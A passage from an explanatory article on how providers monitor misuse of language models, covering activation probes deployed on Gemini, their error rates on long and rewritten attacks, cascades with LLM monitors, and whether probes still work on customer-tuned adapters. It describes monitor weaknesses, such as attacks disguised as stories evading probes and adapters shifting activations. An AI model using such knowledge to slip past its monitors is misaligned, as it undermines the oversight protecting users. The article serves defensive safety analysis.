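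| Can customers still tune models? | only those already using tuned models, until 6 January 2027 | yes, with eleven models listed in May 2026 |
| Do tenants share a base model in memory? | not stated in the fine-tuning guide | possible, because Microsoft uses LoRA, but unconfirmed |
| Does the provider screen training data? | apparently, according to customers | yes, in four categories |
| Does it test the tuned model before release? | yes, in 13 categories | yes, in four categories |
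| What filters live traffic? | not stated in the fine-tuning guide | separate text classifiers, plus abuse monitoring |
| Can the customer change the filter? | not stated in the fine-tuning guide | yes, but turning it off usually needs approval |
| What must the customer do? | evaluate its own model | control inputs and outputs, and test continuously |

The blanks for OpenAI reflect what its fine-tuning guide covers, and they aren't evidence that it leaves live traffic unmonitored.

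### Where probes are already in use

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyberattacks in "user-facing instances of Gemini". The deployed probes may differ from the ones in the paper, but the experiments show which problems Google had to solve before deploying them.

Prompt length was the hardest problem. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost about 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. In a prompt that long, 100 suspicious tokens scoring 10 each would raise the average over all tokens by only about 0.001.

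One solution is to use the highest score instead of the average. The paper's *MultiMax* probe first passes each token's activation through a small neural network, producing a vector yⱼ for token j. It then calculates

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Each vₕ is a learned set of weights, called a head, that can detect a different sign of an attack. The probe adds up the highest token score from each head, so harmless text around an attack can no longer dilute the attack's score.

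However, taking a maximum makes long prompts more likely to set off a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack in the test but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

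The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, then takes the highest of those averages as its score. A single odd token affects this score less than it would affect a plain maximum, but an attack of a sentence or two still produces a high score.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
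|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

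(An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The overall error combines all nine of the paper's tests and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.)

The selected probe solved most of the length problem without training on long examples. It did much worse on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story, missing 42.5% of them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

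The paper also claims that one of its probe designs outperforms all the language models it tested, but its own results don't support that. The design, a variant of the selected probe, had an overall error of 2.50%, which is lower than Flash-Lite's but higher than Flash's 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.21%. The reason to use probes is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

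Combining the two in a cascade worked well. A cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Error was lowest when the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, and rose when it sent more. The error bars are wide enough that the exact ranking is uncertain, but the cascade would be worthwhile even if it only equalled Flash's accuracy, because it costs so much less.

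### Do these probes cover customers' models?

The phrase "user-facing instances of Gemini" doesn't settle whether Google's probes also run on versions that customers have tuned. The paper's main experiments use Gemini 2.5 Flash as Google built it and test changes in the traffic, such as longer prompts, multi-turn conversations and disguised attacks. These changes broke several probes. An adapter would also change the activations.

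Google's probe design would also make an adapter's effect harder to predict. If an adapter shifts every prompt's activations by the same vector, a linear probe's scores all change equally and the prompts keep their ranking. Google's selected probe passes activations through a neural network before scoring them, so the same shift can raise one prompt's score and lower another's. This could damage the ranking as well as the false-positive rate.

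Anthropic also ran a probe on real traffic during the month-long trial of Constitutional Classifiers++. The trial and Google's deployment show that a large provider can check every request with a probe, but they are not evidence that a probe calibrated on one model keeps its false-positive rate on thousands of variants.

Extending Google's method to tuned models would take a lot of work if each adapter needed its own probe. Kramár and colleagues trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the best one, so repeating this for 5,000 adapters would take 500,000 training runs for each design. They also found that the choice of design mattered much more than the starting point. A provider could therefore avoid most of that work by choosing one good design and training it once per adapter, or by keeping a single probe and resetting only its threshold wherever it still ranks inputs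 correctly.
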